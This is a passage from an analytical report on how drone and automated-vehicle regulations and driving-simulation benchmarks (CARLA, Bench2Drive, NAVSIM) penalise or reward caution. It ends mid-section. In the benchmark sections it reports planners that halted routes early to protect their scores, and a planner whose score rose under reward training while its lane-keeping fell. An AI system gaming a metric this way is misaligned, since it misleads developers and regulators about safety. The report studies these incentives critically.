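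The contrast is only partial, because D&R.305 also protects containment in the United States, and another provision of the criteria requires a drone that loses its radio link to carry out a predetermined action immediately, which may be to land or to terminate the flight. Forced descent can also be a drastic precaution, acceptable because the buffer should contain few people or none. Under the European method, an operator can get credit for ending a flight early without anyone first having to decide whether the drone was unreliable.

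### Part 108 and who would define a failure

The proposed Part 108 rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight could make the durability and reliability criteria much less important. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the December deadline passed without a final rule. Ryan also reported that the White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final version since 10 July 2026. The final provisions may therefore differ from those the FAA proposed in August 2025.

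Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that the FAA would have to approve the industry consensus standards that makers would use in place of traditional certification. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the maker would also set the drone's limits, including its speed, range and the weather it can fly in, and operators would have to stay within them. According to Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, the maker would then formally declare that the design meets the standards, which cover testing, noise and cybersecurity, and would take on full liability for the declaration.

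The people who write the standards would thus largely decide whether a precautionary landing counts as a failure. A committee could copy the FAA's zero-failure rule or adopt the exception that the Small UAV Coalition requested twice. Drone companies would probably have more influence on the committee than they had as commenters on the FAA's criteria. They might use that influence to distinguish sound precautionary landings from breakdowns, or they might equally use it to excuse breakdowns. The FAA could miss the difference if it approved the standard without looking closely at its definition of failure.

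Under the proposal, drones would also have to give way less often. Ryan explains that some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, except near airports, in certain controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026. If it takes effect, a drone that lands to keep clear of such an aircraft may be taking a precaution the law no longer requires, and an evaluator will find it harder to decide whether the landing was justified.

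Once a drone is in service, its operator would have to report unplanned landings to the FAA. The law firm Crowell lists these alongside loss of control, security breaches and property damage above $500. Reporting a landing is a much smaller burden for an operator than failing a certification test is for a maker, but both can reveal worn-out equipment. To interpret a report, the FAA would need to know why the drone landed as well as where.

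## Approval of automated vehicles: safety rules, traffic-flow duties and test criteria

The UN and EU rules for automated vehicles contain nothing as strict as the FAA's rule on unplanned landings. Stopping for a pedestrian doesn't count as a failure, and in several situations the car must stop. But both also forbid a vehicle to disrupt traffic, and neither sets a numerical limit on disruption. The chance of approval for a car that often slows or stops as a precaution therefore depends a good deal on who assesses it.

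### The UN rules

The UN forum adopted the rules in two forms in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 falls under the treaty with mutual recognition and is still in its objection period. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under the other treaty and takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of that second treaty should begin adding some or all of the GTR to its own rules, or give the forum its reasons in writing if it can't.

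According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely on a safety case instead of fixed test procedures. The manufacturer must show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an approval authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case. This fits the Japanese co-chair's remark about relying less on strict pass/fail criteria.

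"At least as safe" sets a minimum level of safety but no maximum. A car that stops twice as often as a competent driver can still meet it, provided the extra stops don't cause collisions, such as rear-end collisions. A separate provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic, paragraph 6.1.2.3, limits how cautious the car can be.

Britain was concerned that people might read that paragraph too broadly, because almost any manoeuvre makes somebody else adjust. A car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, for example, holds up the cars behind it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify in the accompanying guidance that normal interactions, such as using on-ramps, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at unprotected turns, do not breach the requirement.

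In all of these examples, other drivers can see why the car is slow. None involves a car that stops because a half-hidden figure might step out from behind a van, when the driver behind may see no reason to stop. The guidance also explains the rules without adding obligations, so even the clear examples would help an assessor interpret "unreasonable" but would not bind anyone to a definition.

The assessor could use the standard of the competent and careful driver, but the manufacturer has a large say in how that standard is defined. Another British proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard. The manufacturer could use a reference driver or list the behaviours expected of a good driver. A related proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs adds that no approach is presumed better than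 another.

The choice of reference driver can decide whether a stop looks excessive. Suppose a manufacturer's reference driver brakes for pedestrians only after they step off the kerb. A car built to match it would never slow for someone behind a van. If an assessor used the same reference driver to judge disruption, they might conclude that a rival's car that did slow was holding up traffic needlessly. An assessor should therefore check whether the reference driver anticipates hazards as well as how quickly it reacts to them.

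Rules for automated vehicles usually provide for a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters when a trip cannot or should not continue. The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to the list of drafting proposals published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the manufacturer must test how the vehicle falls back to this state, and the proposed guidance encourages it to explain why it chose particular scenarios. The experts also recommended deleting an explanation of how two classes of system would handle such fallbacks, because the drafting group had not fully explored the differences.

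Under one proposal on that list, from the engineering body SAE, a collision during the manufacturer's road testing or the authority's confirmatory tests would not automatically fail the vehicle. The manufacturer would have to analyse the collision's root cause and, if the ADS had contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the causes. This is close to what the Small UAV Coalition wanted from the FAA for failed drone flights. If assessors treated disputed stops the same way, they would learn whether the car had detected a real hazard, mistaken a shadow for one or lost a sensor.

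After approval, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring its vehicles. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs lists "systematic or repeated deviations" from the driving requirements among the failures the manufacturer should report. Those requirements include the duty not to disrupt traffic, so a pattern of needless stops would presumably be reportable, but a single needless stop probably wouldn't.

### When an EU vehicle must stop

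*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or between fixed hubs, as well as automated valet parking. It is much more specific than the summaries of the UN rules, and it requires several kinds of stop.

Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. When the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means coming to a safe standstill. It must do the same after a failure that prevents it from driving, and must aim to do so after an accident. Passengers must also have a way to request such a stop. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic, and can move again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone.

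The regulation also covers precaution in ordinary driving. The ADS must act in anticipation when a critical situation could become imminent, for example when pedestrians or cyclists are hidden from view. It must adapt to traffic "in an appropriate safety oriented way", for instance by avoiding disruption, and must "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". It may not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its passengers.

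The Commission applied that last principle to emergency braking. For a vehicle with standing passengers, who might fall if it braked hard, the collision-avoidance formula uses a deceleration of 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in. When a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, it uses 6 m/s², the same as for a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts.

The numerical requirements are weaker on anticipation. If a pedestrian crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a collision. If the pedestrian was hidden, the car only has to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. It can do this by braking hard once the pedestrian appears. Only the general duty to anticipate requires the car to slow down beforehand, and the regulation sets no measure for that duty.

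A car waiting to turn or cross is freer to be cautious. Where there are no more specific traffic rules, drivers with priority should not have to slow down for it. In dense traffic, it may sometimes cross in front of them, but only if they are far enough away in time. The Commission calculates the minimum gap from the approaching car's speed, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s². A driver doing 50 km/h would therefore need about 53 metres to stop, which is a gap of 3.8 seconds at that speed. The rule doesn't set a gap above which the waiting car must go, so the car can't break it by waiting too long, although it may still break the duty not to disrupt traffic.

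### Where the EU tests penalise hesitation

The regulation's general provisions on testing come closest to failing a vehicle for stopping too much. The tests must confirm that the automated driving system avoids "disruption to the flow of traffic", and the Commission gives the example of "blocking the lane because of too many MRMs" (minimal risk manoeuvres). The regulation doesn't specify how many are too many, or how long a vehicle may block the lane.

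The example of disruption, blocking the lane, concerns cars that give up driving. Stopping for a pedestrian who is crossing is part of the driving task, and the regulation lists yielding, slowing and stopping as the proper responses, even away from a marked crossing. The general wording is broader than the example, though, and would also cover a car that hesitates at every junction but never abandons a trip.

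The regulation makes a car stop at the edge of its ODD and also counts frequent stops against it. These rules conflict less than a manufacturer might think, because the manufacturer decides where the edge is and the ADS must anticipate reaching it. A shuttle not designed for heavy rain can check the forecast and wait at the depot, where it blocks nobody. If it instead sets off and halts in the middle of a main road whenever a heavy shower arrives, each stop is right but the planning is poor. A regulator can reasonably count this ability-limited caution against the vehicle if it happens often, since a stationary vehicle in a live lane is itself a danger and may delay an ambulance.

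How the stop comes about also matters, as it does in the FAA's testing. The authority may deliberately disable a component or bring the vehicle to the limits of its ODD, and stopping may be the correct response. If the same fault occurs by itself in traffic, stopping is still correct, but it adds to the number of times the vehicle has blocked a lane. Unlike the FAA, the Commission doesn't count a single such stop as a failure.

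Other provisions restrict specific kinds of hesitation. A vehicle leaving a motorway must not "unnecessarily decelerate" before moving into the exit lane and must change lanes "without undue delay". On a test track, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. It may still slow gently, so the test discourages violent braking more than caution. Tests of emergency braking systems in ordinary cars contain similar limits.

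The engineers know the branch is harmless, so braking hard even once is a clear error. A companion test puts things in the road that the vehicle must not hit, including a dustbin, a fallen bicycle and a ball. A car that did well with the branch because it ignored all small objects would fail with the ball.

The vehicle passes some tests only if it stays in its lane. In these tests, engineers have a motorcycle or car approach from behind or drive alongside, so that changing lanes would be unsafe.

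### Why one drive cannot show that stops are too frequent

Even an excellent vehicle will sometimes have to stop and block a lane, so these stops should be classed with the outcomes that Myers and Saigol would tolerate up to a set rate. A single drive is a poor basis for estimating how often such stops happen, though it can show that a car has broken an absolute rule.

Suppose the authority would accept one lane-blocking stop per 100 hours of driving. This figure is invented, since the Commission gives none. If stops occur independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

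$$e^{-rt}$$

If the authority watched each vehicle for five hours and failed any that blocked a lane, it would fail about one in 20 vehicles that are exactly at the limit for blocking lanes. It would also pass 82 per cent of vehicles that block lanes four times as often.

Over 300 hours, the acceptable vehicle would average three stops and the bad one 12. If the authority allowed up to six stops, it would fail the acceptable vehicle about 3 per cent of the time and pass the bad one a little under 5 per cent.

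An authority is unlikely to ride in a vehicle for 300 hours, but the manufacturer's own test records may cover thousands. The regulation already requires the authority to review the manufacturer's validation results, so it could ask for the number of lane-blocking stops per hour. The Commission suggests no figure for these stops, although a manufacturer could measure their rate within weeks. For putting a new system on the market, it suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, which is too rare to measure before approval.

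A published number would have the same drawback as the ten permitted stops in the invented test earlier. A manufacturer that had reached the limit would have a reason to suppress the next stop, even if it was justified. If the number is left open, there is no exact point at which this incentive begins, but a manufacturer that can't tell where the limit is may try to stay under it by making its vehicle less likely to stop in any situation.

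The cause of each stop matters as much as the total number of stops. The regulation requires the vehicle to record the time and position of every minimal risk manoeuvre and, "as appropriate", the reason for it. An assessor could use those records to set aside stops that passengers requested and concentrate on those caused by faulty sensors.

The EU's list of events to report after approval is more favourable to caution. A manufacturer has one month to report that a vehicle operated outside its ODD or failed to reach a minimal risk condition when it needed to. In both cases, the vehicle kept going when it should have stopped. Unlike California's reporting duties, which cover immobilised vehicles, the list has no entry for stopping too often. However, the manufacturer's yearly report must show that the vehicle still meets the performance requirements, including the duty to avoid disrupting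 traffic.

### Valet parking and the duty to finish

In March 2026 the European Commission added a set of tests in which completing the task does count. They are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers automated valet parking, where a driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car parks itself. The regulation made it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers. Until then, approvals for fully automated vehicles had been limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

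In the basic test, an engineer requests a trip and waits until the car finishes it. The car must drive from the drop-off point to a parking space and, in a second test, from a parking space back to a place where a driver can take over. A car that stops partway and does not finish the trip has not done what the test requires. But the Commission sets no time limit, so a slow car could still pass, and it leaves the pass and fail criteria to the authority.

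Another test requires precaution as part of the task. Engineers place an object in the car's path, for instance behind a bend or just beyond the foot of a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer specifies the system can detect. The car must stop before reaching it and, once the engineers remove it, must "continue in case the intended trajectory is free again".

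A car can fail this test by driving into the object or by remaining stopped after the way is clear. The test reveals little about uncertain situations, because the object is either fully in the way or gone. For example, it doesn't show how long a car should wait when a child has walked behind a pillar and may come back.

The Commission also removed one cause of needless stops. If a brief error in the car's estimated position only makes it appear to have left its ODD, it may carry on as soon as it has confirmed where it is. Elsewhere, the Commission accepts stops caused by poor perception. When engineers cover a sensor, the car must react safely, and stopping would be an obvious way to do so.

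The collision rule is stricter for automated parking than for driving on the road. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, including those that cut in front of it. This absolute rule is practical because a car can nearly always stop in time at such speeds. Yet the Commission also wants the system designed to avoid "any negative effect" on safety and traffic flow. Taken literally, this would make every stop on a busy ramp a defect. The Commission can't have meant that, since one test requires the car to stop for an object, but a demanding authority could still cite the wording.

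### British examiners and undue hesitation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same human standard as the UN rules. The government must write a Statement of Safety Principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Act doesn't score hesitation or limit unfinished trips, which leaves those judgements to the Statement and the officials who apply it.

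British examiners already make similar judgements about people. The marking sheet for the practical driving test has an entry for undue hesitation. A candidate who waits at a roundabout through several safe gaps might get a driving fault, often called a minor, and can pass with up to 15 of these. A fault that could have been dangerous is serious, and one serious fault fails the candidate. Hesitation could become serious if the candidate started to pull out, lost confidence and stopped in the path of another car. An examiner can also mark a serious fault if the candidate keeps making the same minor one.

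The system tolerates some small errors but fails candidates for dangerous ones, and the word "undue" means that justified caution is not penalised. If a candidate waits because a pedestrian seems about to cross, a sensible examiner records no fault. Because the examiner sits in the car and sees roughly what the candidate sees, they can judge the decision without knowing whether the pedestrian would have crossed.

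When a driverless car stops, it may have detected a cyclist whom the assessor in the passenger seat can't see, or it may have misclassified a bin as a child. Both stops look like undue hesitation to the assessor, who needs the sensor record to tell them apart.

The allowance of 15 faults is also hard to apply to an ADS. A candidate drives for about 40 minutes and will probably improve with practice, while an approved ADS may run in a thousand cars. If each car made one needless stop every 40 minutes and drove for ten hours a day, the fleet would make 15,000 of them daily. A fault that an examiner would rightly forgive in one learner could be a serious nuisance in a fleet, which is a good reason to limit faults per hour of driving.

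According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation follows the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions. A vehicle that met the draft GTR could therefore still face stricter criteria in China.

### Which provisions penalise caution

| Provision | Effect on a vehicle that holds back |
|---|---|
| UN: at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Protects caution, unless it causes collisions |
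| UN: no unreasonable disruption of traffic | Leaves the limit to the assessor |
| EU: stop at the edge of the ODD or after a disabling failure | Requires the stop |
| EU: highest priority to human life | Protects caution |
| EU: no lane-blocking through too many minimal risk manoeuvres | Penalises frequent stops, with no number |
| EU: no braking above 5 m/s² for harmless objects | Penalises hard braking only |
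| EU valet parking: finish the trip | Penalises giving up, with no time limit |
| EU valet parking: stop for the object, then continue | Requires the stop, penalises failing to resume |
| British driving test: undue hesitation | Tolerates some, fails it when dangerous or persistent |

Most of the provisions that penalise hesitation are reasonable, because they target needless braking or vehicles that can't cope with their own routes. The risk to justified caution comes mainly from the open-ended duties on traffic flow. Assessors can apply these duties fairly if they look into the reason for each stop, but the wording of the EU's lane-blocking example doesn't prevent them from judging a car only by the queue behind it.

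Leaving so much to assessors could also lead manufacturers to choose whichever approval authority best suits their car, because countries that apply No. 185 will recognise one another's approvals. A manufacturer whose car stops too often could apply to an authority known to be relaxed about traffic flow. One whose car rarely stops for half-hidden pedestrians would look for an authority that worries about queues and accepts a reference driver who brakes late.

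## Progress terms and time limits in driving simulation scores

Under the UN and EU rules, an assessor decides when a vehicle has held up traffic too much. Researchers who rank driving software in simulation need a score for every car, so some of their formulas set an exact penalty for slowness. These rankings are research benchmarks, not certificates. CARLA, the project behind a widely used driving simulator, offers its public ranking free "as a service to the research community". Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Bench2Drive* that their benchmark is meant to complement road testing, not replace it.

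The scores still matter because developers use them to decide which planner to keep. A planner is the software that chooses a car's path and speed. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmark scores increasingly serve as training rewards, or as a way to choose among the paths a planner has generated. Any bias against stopping in the scores can therefore shape a planner long before an approval authority sees the car.

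### What slow driving costs in CARLA

In CARLA's ranking, a planner drives a virtual car along set routes through traffic. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, which is the progress term, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the formula as

$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

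Here R is the percentage of the route completed, n is the number of infractions of each type and p is the factor for that type. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

Driving too slowly is also an infraction. Each time the car completes a quarter of the route, CARLA compares its speed with that of nearby vehicles and can multiply the score by a factor as low as 0.70, depending on the difference. A car can therefore be penalized up to four times. Two full penalties leave 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the score, slightly less than the 0.50 left after hitting a pedestrian.

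Version 2.1, which CARLA introduced in March 2025, adds the penalties up instead of multiplying them. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the formula is

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{R}{1+\sum_j c_j\,n_j}$$

The coefficient c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and up to 0.40 for each quarter of the route driven too slowly. The table compares the two versions for a car that completes its route and commits no other infractions.

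| Infractions on a completed route | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian hit | 50 | 50 |
| Two pedestrians hit | 25 | 33 |
| Far too slow in two quarters | 49 | 56 |
| Far too slow in three quarters | 34 | 45 |
| Far too slow in all four quarters | 24 | 38 |

Under the old formula, a car that drove very slowly for the whole route scored lower than one that hit two pedestrians. The new formula corrects that, but driving very slowly for three quarters of the route still lowers the score more than hitting one pedestrian.

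These are worst cases. A car loses much less if it is only a little slower than the cars around it, or if they are all waiting at the same crossing. The comparison penalises a car most when it slows for something the drivers around it haven't noticed. Myers and Saigol's evaluator might mark that kind of braking as inconsiderate.

Neither version has a gate on collisions. A car that hits a pedestrian loses half its score and drives on. Suppose a car with a clean record stops for somebody 30 per cent of the way along and its planner never finds a moment it rates as safe to continue. CARLA shuts the route down after 180 seconds without any action, and the car keeps its 30 points. Had it driven on, hit the person and finished, it would have scored 50. If r is the share of the route already completed, going on beats staying put for good whenever the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below

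$$2(1-r)$$

At 90 per cent of the route, that is one chance in five. Before the halfway point, even a certain collision scores higher.

A short wait lowers the score much less, because the car can still complete the route if it moves off after the pedestrian crosses. CARLA's formula therefore mainly penalises a failure to resume. In scenarios that can block a car indefinitely, CARLA releases the car after four minutes, with the same penalty as for running a red light. If the car doesn't move while it waits, the three-minute limit on inaction could end the route before then.

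### Planners that stopped to protect their score

CARLA says it changed its formula because of the opposite problem, as participants had discovered they could score higher by ending a route partway than by trying to finish it. For example, a poor planner might hit another vehicle at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the way along. Version 2.0 gives it 40 × 0.6 = 24 points if it halts just before the second collision, but 13 if it finishes. Under version 2.1, finishing scores higher, at about 26 points compared with about 24 for halting.

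*PlanT 2.0* (2025) also notes that when infractions occur at a constant rate, completing more of a route can lower the driving score, especially on long routes. It therefore reports a normalised score for its longest routes.

These early stops prevented some collisions with virtual road users, but they were not responses to danger. A planner tuned this way would stop on an empty street if it had reached the point on the route where stopping gave the best score. Anyone who looked only at its collision count could easily have mistaken it for a careful driver.

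### How Bench2Drive separated speed from the driving score

Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator but replaces the long routes with 220 short ones of about 150 metres. Each contains one of 44 situations, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car cutting in. It keeps the multiplied penalties, but these lower scores less on a short route because there is less time to commit infractions. To show how erratic the penalties are on long routes, Jia and colleagues compare three drives that each complete 90 per cent of a route. The score is 90 with no red lights run, 63 with one and 44 with two.

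Jia and colleagues also found that the driving score's heavy penalties encourage over-conservative driving. This finding can be consistent with the worry about slow-driving penalties. Heavy collision penalties push a planner towards caution and slowness penalties push it away from caution, so the net effect depends on the size of each.

Bench2Drive's developers removed the minimum-speed penalty from the driving score in August 2024, according to its update log, and added a separate measure called efficiency. Efficiency is the car's speed as a percentage of the average speed of nearby vehicles, checked every 5 per cent of the route and averaged. Jia and colleagues made the change because CARLA's four checks per route gave very variable penalties. The change also lets a planner drive slowly and safely without losing points for the slowness itself, and readers can still check its speed separately.

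Efficiency has flaws too. It isn't capped at 100 per cent, so a car going twice as fast as its neighbours scores 200 per cent. It also leaves out any route on which the car fails to reach the first check, so stalling within the first few metres doesn't lower a car's efficiency. Vehicle C's needless stops likewise didn't count against it when the evaluator left stops out.

Bench2Drive's driving score formula does not include speed, but a slow car can still lose score by not finishing its route. Routes have a time limit, and a car that barely moves for more than 60 seconds counts as blocked and fails the route. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran eight planners on all 220 routes and found a correlation of 0.85 between efficiency and driving score. They attribute this to planners that stall or crawl and leave routes incomplete.

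Their paper also gives reason to doubt that the driving score measures safety. They tested a dummy planner that ignores its sensors and steers along the route at a constant 5 metres per second, so it can't slow down for anybody. On a ten-route subset it scored 48.6, close to two of the field's most-cited planners, UniAD and VAD, which scored 53.4 and 52.4. The dummy completed only two of the ten routes without an infraction, so the benchmark's success rate, which requires a clean run, better reflects how badly it drove.

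### Gates in the NAVSIM score

NAVSIM uses recordings of real drives. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and the software works out what would have happened if everyone else had moved exactly as they did in the recording. The original score for each scene is

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

The gates are NC (no at-fault collision), which is zero if the car causes a collision or 0.5 if it hits a static object, and DAC (drivable area compliance), which is zero if the car leaves the road. The other three terms each range from 0 to 1. They are progress (EP), comfort (C) and time-to-collision (TTC), which reflects how close the car comes to a crash.

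A plan that keeps the car where it is, earning nothing for progress and full marks for everything else, scores 7/12, or about 0.58. A plan that makes full progress but passes so close to somebody that it loses the time-to-collision points also scores 7/12, because progress and time-to-collision have equal weights. Staying put is therefore the better choice if the second plan has any chance of ending in a collision, which is a sensible result.

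The incentive for caution is much weaker if the risky plan keeps its time-to-collision points whenever it avoids a crash. Going ahead then has the higher expected score until the risk of a collision reaches 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The gate also zeroes the score for only one scene, and a planner's final score is an average over many, whereas under Myers and Saigol's gate a single blameworthy collision fails the whole system.

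The second version of NAVSIM adds gates for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and doesn't penalise a violation that the human driver in the recording also committed. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, show that a planner can raise its score under this version by driving more cautiously. They replaced the part of an existing planner that chooses its path and speed with one that rates speeds for collision risk. In the harder stage of the test, where the planner starts from positions it did not choose, progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8, but collision avoidance rose from 79.9 to 90.3 and the overall score rose from 31.9 to 38.0.

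### Did SafeDrive lose points for caution?

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive to see whether NAVSIM's quick four-second test predicts how a planner does when the simulated traffic reacts to it. Overall it does so quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores put the planners in the same order.

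The progress term had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while the collision avoidance term had a correlation of only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision avoidance of the eight planners but fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues conclude that it drives too conservatively and loses points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly and running out of time.

Their data don't fit this explanation well. If it were right, it would be good evidence that a driving score can penalise a planner for protecting other road users.

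| Planner | NAVSIM collision avoidance | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |

Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 make less progress than SafeDrive, yet their driving scores are seven and nine points higher. SafeDrive ranks third of the eight for progress, which is also its overall rank on NAVSIM, so a lack of progress can't easily explain why its driving score ranks fifth.

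The slow-driving penalty can't explain it either. Wang and colleagues state that they used results from the Bench2Drive protocol, which leaves that penalty out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit. Hydra-NeXt's score rises from 65.9 under the older CARLA rules to 73.9 under Bench2Drive's. SafeDrive might still have run out of time or become blocked on some routes, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

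They also suggest that small delays compound. A slightly slow car misses a green light, falls further behind while it waits, and eventually runs out of time. This could well happen on a route of several kilometres, but a Bench2Drive route takes about 30 seconds at 5 metres per second, which leaves little time for delays to build up.

The low correlation for collision avoidance has a more ordinary explanation, which Wang and colleagues partly give themselves. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 for collision avoidance, while their progress scores range from 78.7 to 91.3. It is hard to tell which planners are better from a measure on which they barely differ. With so few planners, one outlier also has a large effect. Leaving out SafeDrive raises the correlation for collision avoidance from 0.45 to about 0.67 and the one for progress from 0.83 to 0.89, so the correlation for progress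 is still higher, but by a much smaller margin.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, that the planners differ in their sensors and networks, that the same planner's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run, and that the study can't establish causes. They still recommend adding a slow-driving penalty to NAVSIM. The SafeDrive result only weakly supports this recommendation, and if the penalty were added, developers who train on the NAVSIM score would be training planners to hold back less.

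### The same planner at three levels of caution

Keeping the planner fixed and changing only how cautious it is is more informative. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did this on Bench2Drive with the speed-rating planner that did well on NAVSIM. The planner rates how safe each of seven speeds would be, from zero to 12 metres per second. A controller then picks one of the speeds rated above a threshold, so the researchers could make the car more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining the planner.

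They tried a strict threshold of 0.5 and a lenient one of 0.3, both with the middle accepted speed, and then the lenient threshold with the fastest accepted speed. The driving scores, in that order, were 73.6, 74.3 and 69.5 for the version built on UniAD, and 71.2, 75.0 and 74.5 for the version built on VAD. The lenient threshold with the middle speed scored highest in both versions. The strict threshold, the most careful setting, occasionally made the car stall and came second with UniAD and last with VAD.

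Most of these gaps are smaller than the five points by which a score can vary between runs, so repeating the experiment could change the ranking. But the results give no sign that Bench2Drive's current rules heavily penalise moderate caution or reward making the car as fast as possible. On UniAD, choosing the fastest accepted speed raised efficiency from about 176 to 253 per cent but lowered the driving score.

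SparseDriveV2 also combined caution with a high score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe it as generally cautious, and on a separate set of 48 routes that test whether a car follows a requested speed, it had the lowest efficiency of the planners compared (92 per cent) and the highest driving score (94.6). A planner can evidently drive slowly on these benchmarks and still score well, as long as it finishes the route.

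### What thresholds and averages hide

A score can also affect caution through what it fails to measure. Zhu and colleagues looked for changes in driving that barely move the NAVSIM score. The original version records whether a car drives in the correct direction but gives this no weight. They made 42 matched pairs of paths with nearly equal progress and no collisions. In each pair, one path was in the correct lane and the other was shifted sideways into oncoming lanes. The shifted paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the average difference in score was about 0.00002.

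Training on the score can make such omissions worse. Zhu and colleagues examined ReCogDrive-2B, a planner that first learned to imitate human driving and was then trained further with the NAVSIM score as its reward. During the further training, its score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.993 to 0.982 and its lane keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. But another planner, NoRD, improved both its score and its direction compliance, although its score before the extra training was much lower.

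Thresholds also hide differences between plans. NAVSIM's comfort term is pass or fail, and the planners failed it in only 0.14 per cent of the evaluations, so it rarely distinguishes between plans. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of one planner's candidate plans tied for the highest score even though the car's heading jittered more in some than in others.

Zhu and colleagues studied direction and smoothness rather than precaution, but a pass-or-fail check on the distance from a pedestrian would have the same weakness. A car that barely clears the limit earns as much as one that leaves twice the room. If leaving more room reduces progress even slightly, the car that leaves less gets the higher score. A developer who trains a planner on such a score should expect the distance it leaves to shrink towards the limit.

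### A comfort measure that rewards standing still

Bench2Drive's comfort measure gives high marks to cars that hardly move. It checks acceleration, turning and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) against limits taken from human driving. In the older benchmark that supplied the limits, a single violation fails the entire drive. Jia and colleagues thought this unfair to a car that brakes hard because the vehicle ahead does, so they divided each drive into one-second segments and measured the share that pass.

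A stationary car passes every segment. Jia and colleagues specified that a blocked car should count as smooth because they considered its speed safe for people. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort scores of eight planners and the share of time they spent stationary. UniAD and VAD, which were stationary for almost half the time, had the two best comfort scores and the two worst driving scores.

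Programming errors made the bias worse. The code assumed ten readings a second when the simulator records 20, and it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates look about 57 times too high. As a result, a moving car failed almost every segment. Correcting the errors and smoothing the data properly reduced the correlation between comfort scores and standing still to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal stretches and scored comfort by distance instead of time, so that a car could no longer gain comfort points by waiting. The correlation fell to 0.06.

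A car also fails the comfort check if it brakes hard when it has to. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues make this point in their paper on speed planning, where they decline to report comfort. The limits come from ordinary driving, but Bench2Drive consists of difficult situations in which braking hard is often the right response. The limit on deceleration is 4.05 m/s². The EU's collision-avoidance formula assumes 6 m/s² when a pedestrian is in danger, so a car that braked that hard would fail the check. Because the check is pass or fail, a firm, controlled stop that slightly exceeds the limit counts the same as a violent one.

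Bench2Drive's driving score does not include comfort, so none of this changes the main ranking. It would matter if a developer used the comfort score to choose between planners, or if an authority used it in a certification test.

Scoring by distance doesn't solve the braking problem. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 36 km/h needs about eight metres to stop, which is five or six of the hundred stretches on a typical route. It could fail all of them because it stopped in time for a pedestrian, while a car that kept a steady speed and missed the pedestrian by luck would pass.

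## Limits on unnecessary braking and collision alerts

Bench2Drive's comfort check penalizes a car for braking hard even when the braking prevents a collision. Regulators who test emergency braking can avoid this because they decide beforehand which scenes require braking. They can then count as errors both failing to brake for a real obstacle and braking hard unnecessarily.

### The American braking standard

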